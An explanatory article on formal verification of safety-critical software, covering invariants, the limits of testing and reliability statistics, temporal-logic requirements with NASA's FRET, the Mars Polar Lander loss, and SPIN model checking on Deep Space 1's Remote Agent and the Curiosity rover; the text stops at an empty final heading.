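# Formal verification of safety-critical software, from spacecraft to neural networks

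## What a proof about a program establishes, and what testing cannot

Formal verification uses mathematical analysis to show that a program, or a model of one, has a stated property in every case that the assumptions allow. Engineers use it mostly where a software failure could kill people or lose a spacecraft. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, an account from the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, reports that makers of railway signalling use it, and that Airbus used it to prove properties of parts of the A380's flight control and guidance unit. Testing, the usual way to check software, runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. Each test establishes a fact about one run, while a proof establishes the stated property for every run that meets the conditions its author assumed.

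The mathematics dates from the late 1960s. In 1967 Robert Floyd showed how to attach logical statements to points in a flowchart and prove that each one holds whenever execution reaches it, and in 1969 Tony Hoare turned the idea into rules for reasoning about program text. NASA's interest grew as software took over fault protection that hardware had once provided, and as well-run projects hit what the agency called "quality ceilings", where refining the existing checks no longer removed the remaining defects. NASA's *Formal Methods Specification and Verification Guidebook for Software and Computer Systems* (1995), written for managers, reported that proofs about code had stayed under 10,000 lines, while most proofs about designs concerned systems of some tens of thousands. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Johnson Space Center and Langley Research Center produced a second volume for practitioners,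 NASA's *Formal Methods Specification and Analysis Guidebook* (1997), which used SAFER, a rescue device for spacewalking astronauts, as its running example.

### A water tank in two lines

The 1995 guidebook contains an example small enough to check by hand. A tank holds at most 10 units of cooling water. A sensor comes on when the level is 1 or less, and the controller then adds 9 units. Between one reading and the next the plant uses 1 unit. One cycle makes a program of two lines:

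```
if level <= 1: level = level + 9
level = level - 1
```

The *specification* is a precise statement of what the software must and must not do. Here it is that if the level starts a cycle between 0 and 10, it stays between 0 and 10 throughout. The proof has two cases. A level of 0 or 1 rises to 9 or 10 and then drops to 8 or 9. A level from 2 to 10 skips the first line and drops to between 1 and 9. The level stays within the limits in both cases, and since each cycle starts where the last one ended, the property holds for as long as the program runs. Logicians call such a statement, true every time execution reaches a given point, an *invariant*.

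NASA deliberately put a mistake in its first version, which gave the next level as L + fill(L) − usage. Since fill(L) is already the whole level after filling, the formula counts the old water twice. The attempted proof fails at a level of 9, where the formula gives 17 units in a tank that holds 10. The guidebook concedes that a careful reader would probably have caught this mistake, but the same mistake is much harder to see in many pages of requirements.

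That the plant draws 1 unit per cycle is an *environment assumption*, a condition on sensors, hardware or surroundings on which the proof relies. If the plant drew 3 units, a level of 2 would leave the sensor off and the tank would run dry, even though the proof contained no error. The specification is also questionable because it permits an empty tank, which no operator of a cooling system wants. The program does end every cycle with at least 1 unit, but the specification does not require this, so a later change could let the tank run empty without violating the specification.

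The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to establish what it is meant to. It includes the specification, the assumptions, the proof tool, the compiler and the processor. Engineers have found defects in systems with proofs, often in these parts. A machine can recheck the logical steps of a proof, but it can't check that a formal statement matches what people meant by an English sentence.

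A method is *sound* if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false under the stated assumptions. A crude analyser might track only the lowest and highest possible level and ignore the condition in the first line. It would add 9 to a range of 0 to 10, get 9 to 19, and warn that the tank could overflow. The overflow cannot occur, so the warning is a *false alarm* that an engineer has to investigate, but the analyser is still sound because it has not reported a false property as proved. A tool that tried three starting levels and then reported a proof would be unsound, even though its verdict on this program would be correct.

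### Three families of methods, and what each gives up

Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a system model for a violation. For the tank, it would visit at most eleven levels. Deductive verification turns code and its contract into logical formulas and proves them, much like the two-case argument above. The contract states what callers must ensure and what the function then guarantees. Abstract interpretation runs the program on sets of values that cover all real executions, as the crude analyser did with ranges.

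No tool from any family can decide every property of every program. This follows from an argument Alan Turing made in 1936, applied here to the tank. Suppose a tool could take any program and always report, correctly and in finite time, whether that program ever empties the tank. One could then write a program that runs the tool on its own code, empties the tank if the tool reports "never", and otherwise does not empty it. Either report would be wrong, so the tool cannot exist. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A real computer has finite memory, so a tool could in principle enumerate its states, but a single kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² of them.

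So each verification method gives something up. Model checking gives up generality. Engineers usually supply a finite model or a bounded piece of the problem, and the search may still exhaust the computer's memory. Deductive verification handles unbounded data and intricate properties but requires human labour, since somebody usually has to find the invariants and help the prover when it cannot complete a proof. Abstract interpretation can run unattended on large programs but produces false alarms. Many everyday bug-finding tools give up soundness instead, which is sensible when the goal is to find bugs rather than to gain assurance.

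Despite these losses, engineers can still verify a good deal. Miller describes a cockpit display manager whose five components had between 9.8 × 10⁹ and 1.5 × 10³⁷ reachable states. His colleagues checked 563 properties of it with a model checker and found 98 errors in early versions of the design.

### How far testing can go

Eleven tests would cover the tank completely. A function with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ cases, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and running them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Most control software also stores information about earlier inputs, so complete testing would have to cover sequences of inputs, which increases the total further.

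Other engineers can accept incomplete testing because they can interpolate between results. If a beam holds 5 tonnes and 10 tonnes, it will hold 7. Butler and Johnson (1993), in *Formal Methods for Life-Critical Software*, point out that this inference depends on smooth behaviour. Software's behaviour changes abruptly, and changing one bit of the input can make the program execute a branch that no test has covered.

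Testers can still estimate how often the program fails by sampling inputs as they occur in service. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λt is about 3. So after t hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/t. Some civil aircraft equipment must average less than one failure per 10⁹ hours. Demonstrating that rate takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on ten thousand.

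Butler and Finelli (1993) base their argument on similar arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They take a requirement of one failure in 10⁹ ten-hour flights, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing until the first failure would then take over 1.1 million years on average with one specimen, and 114 years with 10,000. Most of the paper argues against possible ways to avoid such long tests.

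One of these is the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how failures become rarer as testers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to an experimental program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. According to the fitted model, a system that handles ten inputs a second would reach the required reliability once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

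Another is redundancy, in which three teams write the program separately and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, then at one execution a second the voted system fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the failures are not independent, that probability could be anything from zero to about 1%. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. Measuring how often versions fail together does not solve the problem, because coincident failures must be at least as rare as the system's target failure rate, and observing anything so rare takes as long as testing the whole system.

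The argument weakens for systems that rarely receive input. By Butler and Finelli's own figures, a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.32 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. Digital flight control samples its inputs ten times a second or more, so its testing can't be shortened this way.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after considering a broader range of evidence. They judged that growth models, long testing, redundancy and good engineering practice, even combined, would fall short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they thought the message still valid but objected to readers who had drawn a fixed numerical ceiling from it, because the limit depends on the system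 and on the evidence that one can collect. Faster computers had meanwhile made very long simulated tests practical, but such tests leave doubt about the test oracle, the means by which testers judge each output right or wrong.

Butler and Johnson called techniques that avoid faults, including formal methods, the only intellectually defensible way to produce life-critical software. Butler was more careful in his work with Finelli. If nobody can measure reliability at this level, then experiments can't show that formal verification achieves it or that it works better than redundant versions of the software, so the choice has to rest on extrapolation or another kind of reasoning.

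### Combining prior evidence with tests

The 3/t rule uses nothing except the test record. An assessor usually knows more: how the developers worked, what they proved, how similar systems fared. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, put such knowledge into one number, the probability p that the software contains no fault of the kind that matters. If a faulty program fails on any one flight with probability q, then

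P(no failure in n flights) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as n grows, so evidence from analysis can support a claim about the whole life of a fleet, which flight tests alone cannot do. The second term decays towards zero, and a clean test record helps with it by making a large q less credible.

Since q is unknown, the assessor assumes its worst value, that of a fault rare enough to have escaped the tests but common enough to appear later. If p = 0.9 and 1,000 test flights have passed without failure, the worst case for the next 9,000 flights is a fault that appears about once in 3,800 flights, and the chance of no failures is about 93%. Over 100 million flights, the worst-case chance falls to roughly 90%, so the test flights add almost no confidence. Rushby and colleagues answer that regulators need confidence only in the first months of a small fleet. If nothing fails,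 those months of passenger flights become evidence for the next period, with more aircraft, and so on.

The weak point of the scheme is p. The scheme's proponents offered it as a hypothesis and suggested asking certifiers for estimates and searching service records. For formal proof, a useful figure would be how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting it.

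The formula treats flights as independent trials, but Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that a test oracle that misses true failures produces the same clean record as good software, and that an assessor with no other evidence to rule out a faulty oracle may gain nothing from more tests.

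*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) presents a recent version of the method in which the assessor states only how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of several ranges, instead of giving a complete prior distribution. The assessor can then calculate the lowest chance of future failure-free operation that is consistent with those statements and the test results. This lower bound applies to one claim under one statistical model, and a prior that is cautious for one question may be too optimistic for another.

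### What tests reach that proofs do not

A test on the finished system exercises the compiled code, the processor, the wiring and the valve together. The proof about the tank covered only two lines of program text and a number called `level`. If the sensor sticks, or the valve delivers 7 units instead of 9, the proof is still correct, but the plant has a problem that only work on the equipment is likely to reveal.

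A proof about source code usually doesn't establish how long the code takes to run, and a refill command that arrives late is as bad as one that never comes. Kästner (2015), of the tool maker AbsInt, says in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* that sound bounds on execution time are possible even for complex single-core processors if their behaviour is predictable, but that no such guarantee exists for some architectures. He advises choosing a predictable processor. Designers who can't do so can only measure execution times, and the longest time they measure may not be the longest possible.

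Engineers can check their assumptions about a program's surroundings only by observation. Whether the plant really uses 1 unit between readings, for example, depends on its pumps and pipes. If the tank runs dry during a trial because the pumps draw 3 units, the engineers learn that their assumption was false, which no proof based on that assumption could have shown them. NASA's 1995 guidebook therefore treats proof as a complement to testing, one that frees testers to concentrate on a smaller or more troublesome set of cases. Aviation rules separately govern how much of the code those tests must exercise.

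## Writing requirements that can be proved

Even the water tank's one-sentence specification allowed the tank to run empty. A spacecraft or an aircraft has hundreds of requirements, most of them in English, and a proof tool can't use them until somebody turns them into formulas. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) describe knowing which properties to specify as one of the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods.

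### Formulas about time

The tank's limits applied at every moment separately, but a lander's requirements relate one moment to another. For example, its engines must stop after it touches the ground and not before. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic to state such requirements on programs. A common version, linear temporal logic, treats one run of a system as an endless sequence of states and evaluates a formula at each position. It adds four main operators to ordinary logic.

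| Operator | Symbol | True at a position when |
|---|---|---|
| always p | G p | p is true there and at every later position |
| eventually p | F p | p is true there or at some later position |
| next p | X p | p is true at the following position |
| p until q | p U q | q is true there or later, and p is true at every position before that |

The formula `always (contact → eventually engines_off)` means that whenever the lander is in contact with the ground, its engines are off then or at some later time. Names such as `contact` must refer to something definite, which is easy to ensure for a lander but much harder for a general-purpose AI system.

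The formula `engines_on until contact` forbids an early shutdown, but by the definition above it is also false on any run in which contact never happens. No software can guarantee contact, so engineers often use a weaker "until" that also accepts runs in which p stays true for ever.

A *safety property* rules out a bad event, such as a lander's engines shutting down in mid-air, and a finite piece of a run is enough to show a violation. A *liveness property* requires a good event to happen eventually, and no finite piece of a run can refute it because the event might still come. A specification usually needs both, since a lander that never shuts down its engines satisfies every rule against shutting them down early. But "eventually" is often too weak for control software, because a shutdown an hour after landing would satisfy it. Adding a deadline, such as 50 milliseconds after landing, makes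 the requirement a safety property, since a recording of those 50 milliseconds shows whether the software met it.

### From restricted English to a formula

FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, is an open-source program from NASA's Ames Research Center for people who would rather not write temporal logic by hand. They write in a restricted English called FRETISH, which has a fixed order of fields:

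```
scope  condition  component  shall  timing  response
```

Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. Farrell and colleagues give this example from a hospital lung ventilator:

```
in StartUpMode mode when initDone Controller
  shall at the next timepoint satisfy SelfTestMode
```

The scope is start-up mode, the condition is that initialisation has finished, and the controller must then enter its self-test at the next step. A simpler requirement, that a rover "shall always satisfy battery > 0", becomes G(battery > 0). According to *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), FRET produces one formula that refers to future times and another that refers to past times, both in a temporal logic with time limits. The past-time formula suits a monitor on a running robot, which can store earlier readings but has no access to later ones. FRET also provides diagrams and a simulator so that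 requirement writers can compare the formula with what they meant.

When a requirement leaves out the timing field, FRET defaults to "eventually". Someone who writes that the controller "shall satisfy engines_off", and intends this to happen immediately, therefore gets a liveness property, which no finite test can show to be violated.

Farrell and colleagues used FRET on four systems, including an aircraft engine controller. Collins Aerospace supplied 14 requirements in English and 20 test cases for the controller, and the team ended with 42 formal requirements. The 28 additions came from the test cases and from conversations with the company's experts. The industrial partner said in *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) that the tool was useful because "it forces you to think about the actual meaning". The growth from 14 to 42 requirements supports that opinion, though it comes from only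 one partner.

FRETISH has no way to write "for every" or "there exists", so 7 of the 28 requirements in the team's rover study needed extra variables. A formula can also match its English sentence exactly and still be too weak. In a study of a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages, one requirement was that the spacecraft's position must never equal its target's position. If "position" means a single point in each body, two solid objects will collide long before their positions are equal, and both the sentence and the formula permit the collision.

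### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander as it arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) expresses little doubt about the probable cause: the software shut down the descent engines while the lander was still in the air. However, the review board had no telemetry from the descent and could not rule out other failures.

Each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two touchdown readings in a row as a landing. It had to cut the thrust within 50 milliseconds of contact, or the lander might tip over. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could make a sensor signal touchdown for a moment. If the false signal lasted for two readings, the software set a flag for that leg, and no later step cleared it.

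At 40 metres the software checked the sensors and rejected any that was still reporting touchdown. A sensor whose false signal had ended passed the check, but the flag set by that signal remained, so the software stopped the engines. By JPL's calculation the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. NASA's *Entry, Descent And Landing* gives the planned speed as 2.4 metres per second. Engineers corrected the code for the lander due to fly in 2001 with one line that clears the flag at each reading.

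Leg tests had produced false signals lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds on average. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always spans two readings, and one shorter than 10 milliseconds never does. Engineers twice unfolded the 2001 lander's three legs in a cold vacuum chamber, and each time at least one leg gave a signal that would have stopped the engines early.

The system requirements did contain a sentence meant to prevent this. It said that use of the sensor data was not to begin until 12 metres above the surface, which the project later changed to 40. The software requirements included everything else in that group but omitted this sentence, so no test checked it. FRET would not have caught the omission by itself. Its users can record that one requirement is the child of another, but *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a paper on a robot that helps people dress, notes that this link is purely organisational.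 FRET does not check that the children together imply the parent.

Restoring the sentence might not have been enough either. The obvious way to formalise it is

```
always (shutdown → below_40m)
```

and the faulty code satisfies this formula. It stored the false signal high above the surface but acted on it only after passing 40 metres. A formula that exposes the fault has to link the shutdown to what the sensor reports at that moment:

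```
always (shutdown → touchdown_now and touchdown_previous)
```

The two names stand for a leg sensor's current reading and its reading 10 milliseconds earlier. The lander has three legs, and the condition must be true of at least one. The faulty code violates this formula at 40 metres, where the flag is set but the sensor correctly reports no contact. A model checker could produce the whole sequence as a counterexample: the leg unfolds, two readings indicate touchdown, the signal ends, the lander passes 40 metres and the engines stop.

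It would find that sequence only if the model let a healthy sensor report touchdown in mid-air for two or more readings. If the modeller assumed that a sensor either works perfectly or sticks permanently on, the faulty code would pass, because the check at 40 metres rejects a stuck sensor. The project's engineers had tested a sensor stuck on, and JPL's board found that the good result gave them some confidence in the software. A component test on 16 June 1997 had recorded such false signals from healthy sensors, but the team reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later without considering them, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there.

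Proving the formula for the corrected code would still leave the assumption that, in the last 40 metres, a sensor that has passed the check gives two touchdown readings in a row only when its leg is on the ground. The legs finish unfolding about a minute before the lander reaches that height, so their jolt should be over by then. Electrical interference is harder to rule out, since the board noted that the sensor circuit had no filter against it.

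### Checks before any code exists

NASA's 1997 guidebook concentrates on requirements and high-level designs because, according to NASA, formal methods had been most productive there. The lander's requirements can illustrate several checks that engineers can run at that stage.

A set of requirements is consistent if at least one run satisfies them all. The lander's software had to start sampling the sensors before atmospheric entry, to keep the processor's load steady, but it was not to use the data until an altitude of 40 metres. If an engineer formalises "use" as "read", these two requirements contradict each other and a solver will report the conflict. The engineer must then decide what "use" means. The definition matters even for the corrected code because, according to the board's flow chart, that code could combine one reading from just above 40 metres with one from just below.

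Consistent requirements may still be impossible to implement. Suppose the engines may stop only after two touchdown readings, and must stop within 50 milliseconds of contact. Many runs satisfy both requirements, but if the lander touches down and none of the three sensors reports it, the engines must stop without the readings required for shutdown. Requirements are *realisable* if some program can meet them whatever its surroundings do within the stated assumptions. FRET can check this, and if the check failed here, the engineers would need to add an assumption that at least one sensor works.

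Engineers can also check that the requirements cover every case. By the time the lander reaches 40 metres, a sensor may never have given two touchdown readings in a row, may still be giving them, or may have given them earlier and stopped. The software requirements covered a sensor that was still reporting touchdown, but had no rule for one that had stopped. A table with a row for each of these three histories would have had an empty row, showing the gap. This check also depends on somebody realising that earlier readings matter, because a table of only current readings would have looked complete.

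Another check is to give the tool a statement that should be false, such as "the engines never shut down". It should return an ordinary landing as a counterexample. If it reports a proof instead, something is wrong with the requirements or assumptions. For example, an engineer might have mistakenly written that a sensor reports touchdown only once the engines are off. Since the engines may stop only after a touchdown reading, they can then never stop. The formula about `shutdown` becomes true because no shutdown ever occurs, and anyone who looked only at the successful proof would miss the mistake.

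*Experiences Using Lightweight Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling* (Easterbrook, Lutz and colleagues, 1998) describes three case studies of this kind of early analysis, two from the International Space Station and one from the Cassini mission to Saturn. All three concerned fault protection, the software that detects and responds to failures on board a spacecraft. The teams modelled the requirements while the projects were still changing them, tested key properties of the models, and reported their findings so that the projects could improve the English documents. The modelling helped to identify weaknesses in all three cases. The researchers concluded that the benefits more than outweighed the work of maintaining formal and informal versions side by side. This is the judgement of people who did the modelling, but it answers the common objection that formalising requirements is wasted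 effort until they have stopped changing.

### When the requirement is wrong

These checks compare requirements with one another or with what their writers expect, so they can't detect a mistaken belief about the world that everyone involved shares.

Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was giving a false reading, and that it pushed the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter such a movement. The investigators found that this assumption followed industry guidelines but was incorrect, and that the single-sensor design had met the certification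 requirements because of it. An engineer could have proved that MCAS commands the nose down when the reading is high. To prove that it does so only when the true angle is high, the engineer would have had to assume that the sensor was right, and a reviewer could have challenged that assumption.

ispace (2023) reported that its lander slowed almost to a stop about 5 kilometres above the Moon in April 2023, when the Japanese craft's software estimated the altitude as zero. The lander kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, and then fell. On the way to the landing site it had crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and the measured altitude had risen sharply. The software contained a filter that rejected measurements far from the estimated altitude, in case the sensor failed. The software classified the correct measurement as a fault and ignored the sensor from then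 on.

The company said that the software "did not perform as expected", not that it met its written requirements. By the same account, though, engineers had included the filter deliberately, and it did reject a measurement that differed widely from the estimate. A proof of that behaviour would have rested on the assumption that only a faulty sensor produces such a large difference. ispace had changed the landing site after the critical design review of February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. An assumption about the flight path needed checking again when the path changed, as it did with Ariane 5, whose designers reused software from a rocket with a different trajectory. If the requirements had included a limit on how steeply the ground could rise along the route, engineers could have compared that limit with a map of the new route.

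## Checking every order of events in concurrent software

The Mars Polar Lander's fault depended on the order of a few events on one leg. In most flight software, the order of events can also vary because several tasks share a processor and its memory. The operating system switches between the tasks at times the programmers don't choose, and a program that works under one pattern of switches can fail under another. Testers seldom control the pattern, but a model checker checks every pattern that its model allows.

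### From two tasks to an error trace

Suppose two tasks each add 1 to a shared count of received commands. Each task copies the count and then, in a separate step, writes back the copy plus 1.

An engineer first models the tasks. Each state of the model records the count, how far each task has got, and any copy that a task still needs. The engineer then states a property, for example that the count is 2 once both tasks have finished. From the starting state, the model checker follows one possible step after another, then goes back to try the alternatives. It stores each new state so that it never explores the same one twice, and the search ends when no new states remain.

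This model has 12 reachable states. If all of them satisfied the property, the checker would report no violation, and the property would be proved for the model. But in one state both tasks have finished and the count is 1. The checker returns the steps that lead there:

1. Task A copies 0.
2. Task B copies 0.
3. Task A writes 1.
4. Task B writes 1.

The four steps can occur in six orders, and four of the six lose an addition. The usual fix is a *critical section*, a stretch of code that the other tasks cannot interrupt.

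The model checker SPIN searches in this way. Bell Labs began developing it in the early 1980s and has offered it free since 1989. Users write models in a language called PROMELA and state properties as checks inside the model or as formulas in temporal logic.

Liveness properties, such as `always (fault → eventually alarm)`, fail only on endless runs, so SPIN checks them with a method that Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper published in 1986. SPIN negates the formula and builds a small automaton, a diagram of states and arrows, that accepts exactly the endless runs that break the requirement. For this formula, the automaton can enter an accepting state whenever a fault occurs and can stay there only while no alarm sounds.

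SPIN moves the automaton and the model forward together. The model has finitely many states, so if any run breaks the requirement, some run does so by repeating a loop forever. SPIN looks for a reachable loop that passes through an accepting state. Such a loop describes an endless run in a finite number of steps, so SPIN can print it as an error trace. If there is no such loop, every run of the model satisfies the formula.

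### State explosion

Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three in about 5.6 × 10¹² ways. Storing visited states avoids much repeated work, because many orders lead to the same state. If a state records only how far each task has got, two tasks have 11 × 11 = 121 states and three have 1,331. But each additional task or piece of data multiplies the total. The Curiosity rover runs 120 tasks. If each could be at only two points in its code, they would have 2¹²⁰ combined states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶. Engineers call this growth *state explosion*.

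*Partial-order reduction* skips orders that make no difference. If two tasks each update their own private variable, either order produces the same result, so the checker needs to explore only one, provided that the property being checked does not depend on the state in between. If all the steps of two ten-step tasks were independent in this way, the checker could follow a single order through 21 states instead of visiting all 121.

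*Abstraction* removes details from the model. For example, a 32-bit counter has about 4.3 billion values. If a program only checks whether the counter has changed, the model may need just a few of those values, or only a yes-or-no variable that records the result.

### A published queue with a flawed proof

In 2000 David Detlefs and colleagues published an algorithm for a two-ended queue that lets tasks add and remove items at either end without locking each other out. It relies on an instruction called DCAS, which compares two memory locations with expected values and writes new values to both only if both match. No other task can intervene while it runs. To add an item at one end, a task prepares the item and then uses DCAS to attach it. If another task has changed that end of the queue in the meantime, DCAS fails and the first task tries again.

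The publication included a four-page summary of a correctness proof. A few years later, a master's student tried to formalise that proof in the proof assistant PVS and discovered that both the proof and the algorithm were wrong. He and others then proved a corrected version. Each proof attempt took several months. Leslie Lamport later showed that a model checker could expose the flaws in less than two days, most of which went into writing the model.

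Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used the original algorithm to demonstrate a tool that extracts SPIN models directly from C code. In their test, one task (the writer) adds the numbers 0 to 9 and another (the reader) removes them, checking that they arrive in order. In the trace that SPIN returned, the writer prepares an item containing 0 and pauses just before the DCAS that would attach it. The reader requests an item and receives 0 before the writer has finished adding it. With the writer still paused, the reader requests another item and receives 0 again instead of the expected 1.

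The run took about 12 seconds, of which verification took 0.02. The tools spent the rest extracting the model, then generating and compiling the checking program.

The demonstration also shows why engineers have to read error traces. Both tasks used the right-hand end of the queue, so if the writer had added 0 and 1 before the reader started, a correct queue would have returned 1 first and failed the same check. But receiving 0 twice when the writer supplied it only once is wrong for any queue. If SPIN had found no violation, the result would have applied only to one writer, one reader and ten items at one end.

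### The Remote Agent, before and after flight

The Remote Agent was an artificial-intelligence system that planned a spacecraft's activities, carried out the plans and diagnosed faults. NASA tested it in May 1999 on the probe Deep Space 1. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a group at NASA's Ames Research Center used SPIN in 1997 on part of the Executive, the component that carried out the plans. The group turned about 3,000 lines of LISP into 500 lines of PROMELA. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks and the verification about one week. SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in 20 seconds or less.

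Tasks in the Executive could lock a condition they depended on, such as a camera being switched on. A monitoring task compared these locks with the actual state of the spacecraft. The group checked whether every task released its locks before it ended, and whether tasks would eventually stop if a locked condition they relied on failed. SPIN exposed five errors. Four came from tasks interleaving in unexpected ways, and the fifth only made some code run twice.

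One of the four was in the monitoring task, which in outline did this:

```
repeat:
    check the locks
    if no event has arrived since the last check:
        wait for an event
```

The task kept a count of events so that it could detect any that arrived while it was busy. But if an event arrived after the task compared the counts and before it began to wait, the task would go to sleep without responding to it. The group suggested putting the comparison and the wait inside one critical section.

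The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. The next morning the ground team saw that the agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop thrusting. Two tasks in the Executive had reached a *deadlock*, each waiting for a signal from the other. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues) attributes the deadlock to a missing critical section in the code that executed plans. As with the error in the monitoring task, a signal could arrive between the comparison and the wait.

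The developers had tested the system heavily and fixed over 800 bugs in six months. The tasks had gone through the same race thousands of times on the ground without deadlocking. The team quickly wrote a patch, but the mission's managers did not send it because they judged that it needed more testing and thought a second deadlock unlikely. The Remote Agent ran again that Friday for six hours with the fault still in place, and met its remaining objectives.

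Havelund's group could not have found the error in 1997, because the faulty code did not yet exist. The group was also evaluating the technique and did not have the resources to check the whole Executive.

After the deadlock, the group gave itself a weekend to find the error without help from the people who had already diagnosed it. The group had the source code and knew that the failure involved signals between the planner and the Executive. Some members extracted about 700 lines that looked suspicious and gave them to the others without saying what they suspected. The others built a small model in Java, and the group's own tool, Java PathFinder, translated it into PROMELA. SPIN then found the deadlock that had occurred in space.

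This success came from combining code reading with model checking. Members of both teams had recognised the pattern from 1997, which greatly narrowed the search, as Havelund and colleagues acknowledge. SPIN confirmed a suspicion about a small piece of code, but the experiment did not show whether it could have found the error in the full Executive.

To make the Java model small enough to check, the group replaced the event counter, which could grow without limit, with one that counted 0, 1, 2 and then returned to 0. Nobody proved that this change preserved the program's errors. It could also introduce a new error. If three events arrived between two checks, the counter would be back at its old value and the task would miss them.

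The group later built a tool that automated a safer abstraction. It replaced the counters with yes-or-no facts, such as whether a task's count equals the event's count. When a new event arrives, a "yes" becomes "no". If the answer was already "no" and the other stored facts don't determine the new answer, SPIN tries both. The simplified program therefore includes every behaviour of the original and possibly some extra ones. A proof that no error occurs in it also holds for the original, but an error trace may be a false alarm.

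### Curiosity and the limits of a hand-made model

JPL used SPIN more routinely for the Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in August 2012. Its engineers checked the algorithm that decides which of the two main computers takes control at start-up, the file system for flash memory, and the data management subsystem. They extracted models of some critical algorithms directly from the C code.

The data-management module had about 45,000 lines of C, too many to extract a model from directly, so the engineers worked with its designer to write a SPIN model of about 1,600 lines by hand. Checks on models like this usually revealed subtle concurrency errors, which the developers could then correct. For the file system, the engineers ran the model checker after every change to the code and often found newly introduced mistakes.

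Each line of the data-management model stood for about 28 lines of C. When such a model produces an error trace, engineers can check whether the real code could follow it. They can't check a report of "no violation" in the same way, because the modeller may have removed the detail that causes a failure. All the errors that Havelund's group found in its 1997 model were also in the LISP program, but the model contained only a few tasks and conditions, and the group acknowledged that its simplifications might have hidden errors.

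### Why JPL did not prove its file system correct

In January 2004, JPL's Spirit rover stopped communicating properly 18 Martian days after landing. At each start-up, its file system reserved memory based on the number of files, including deleted ones. Spirit eventually had so many files that it ran out of memory and restarted repeatedly. JPL wanted a reliable file system for later missions, so it decided to write its own.

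Flash memory makes that difficult. Software can write a page only once before erasing it, and it must erase a whole block of pages at a time. The file system therefore has to keep moving data, spread the wear across the blocks, work around failed hardware, and leave the data consistent whenever the computer resets.

*Establishing Flight Software Reliability*, by Groce, Havelund and colleagues, describes JPL's attempt to prove its design correct with ACL2, a theorem prover that needs considerable human guidance. After about three months and more than 230 theorems, the team had proved the partial correctness of one function, which creates a directory, meaning that the function gives the right result if it finishes. The team struggled to find statements general enough for the prover to use, and to show that no directory could end up inside itself. Even a finished proof of the design would not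 have shown that the C code implementing it was correct.

The requirements and the hardware's behaviour also kept changing, so the team judged a full proof infeasible within the mission's time and budget. The researchers still expected proof to become more practical.

Automatic tools had trouble even with small pieces of the code. In *Putting Flight Software Through the Paces with Testing, Model Checking, and Constraint-Solving*, Groce, Holzmann and colleagues describe a 50-line function that tidies up file paths. BLAST and MAGIC, which build abstract models automatically, produced neither a proof nor a counterexample. CBMC, which checks executions up to a chosen length, verified the function for paths of up to 6 characters but ran out of time on longer ones.

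SPIN ran the actual C function. It chose the inputs, recorded the program's memory, and restored earlier memory states to try alternatives. It could handle much longer names after the team reduced the alphabet to the special characters and one ordinary character.

The team applied the same technique to whole file systems, choosing sequences of operations and comparing the results with those of a second file system. This checked the C code itself rather than a model that might omit details, but SPIN could explore only part of the enormous number of states. Groce and colleagues therefore call this a form of systematic testing. Together with random testing, it revealed hundreds of errors, but on one low-level storage module, SPIN found only one interesting error that random tests had missed.

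### What automatic verifiers manage now

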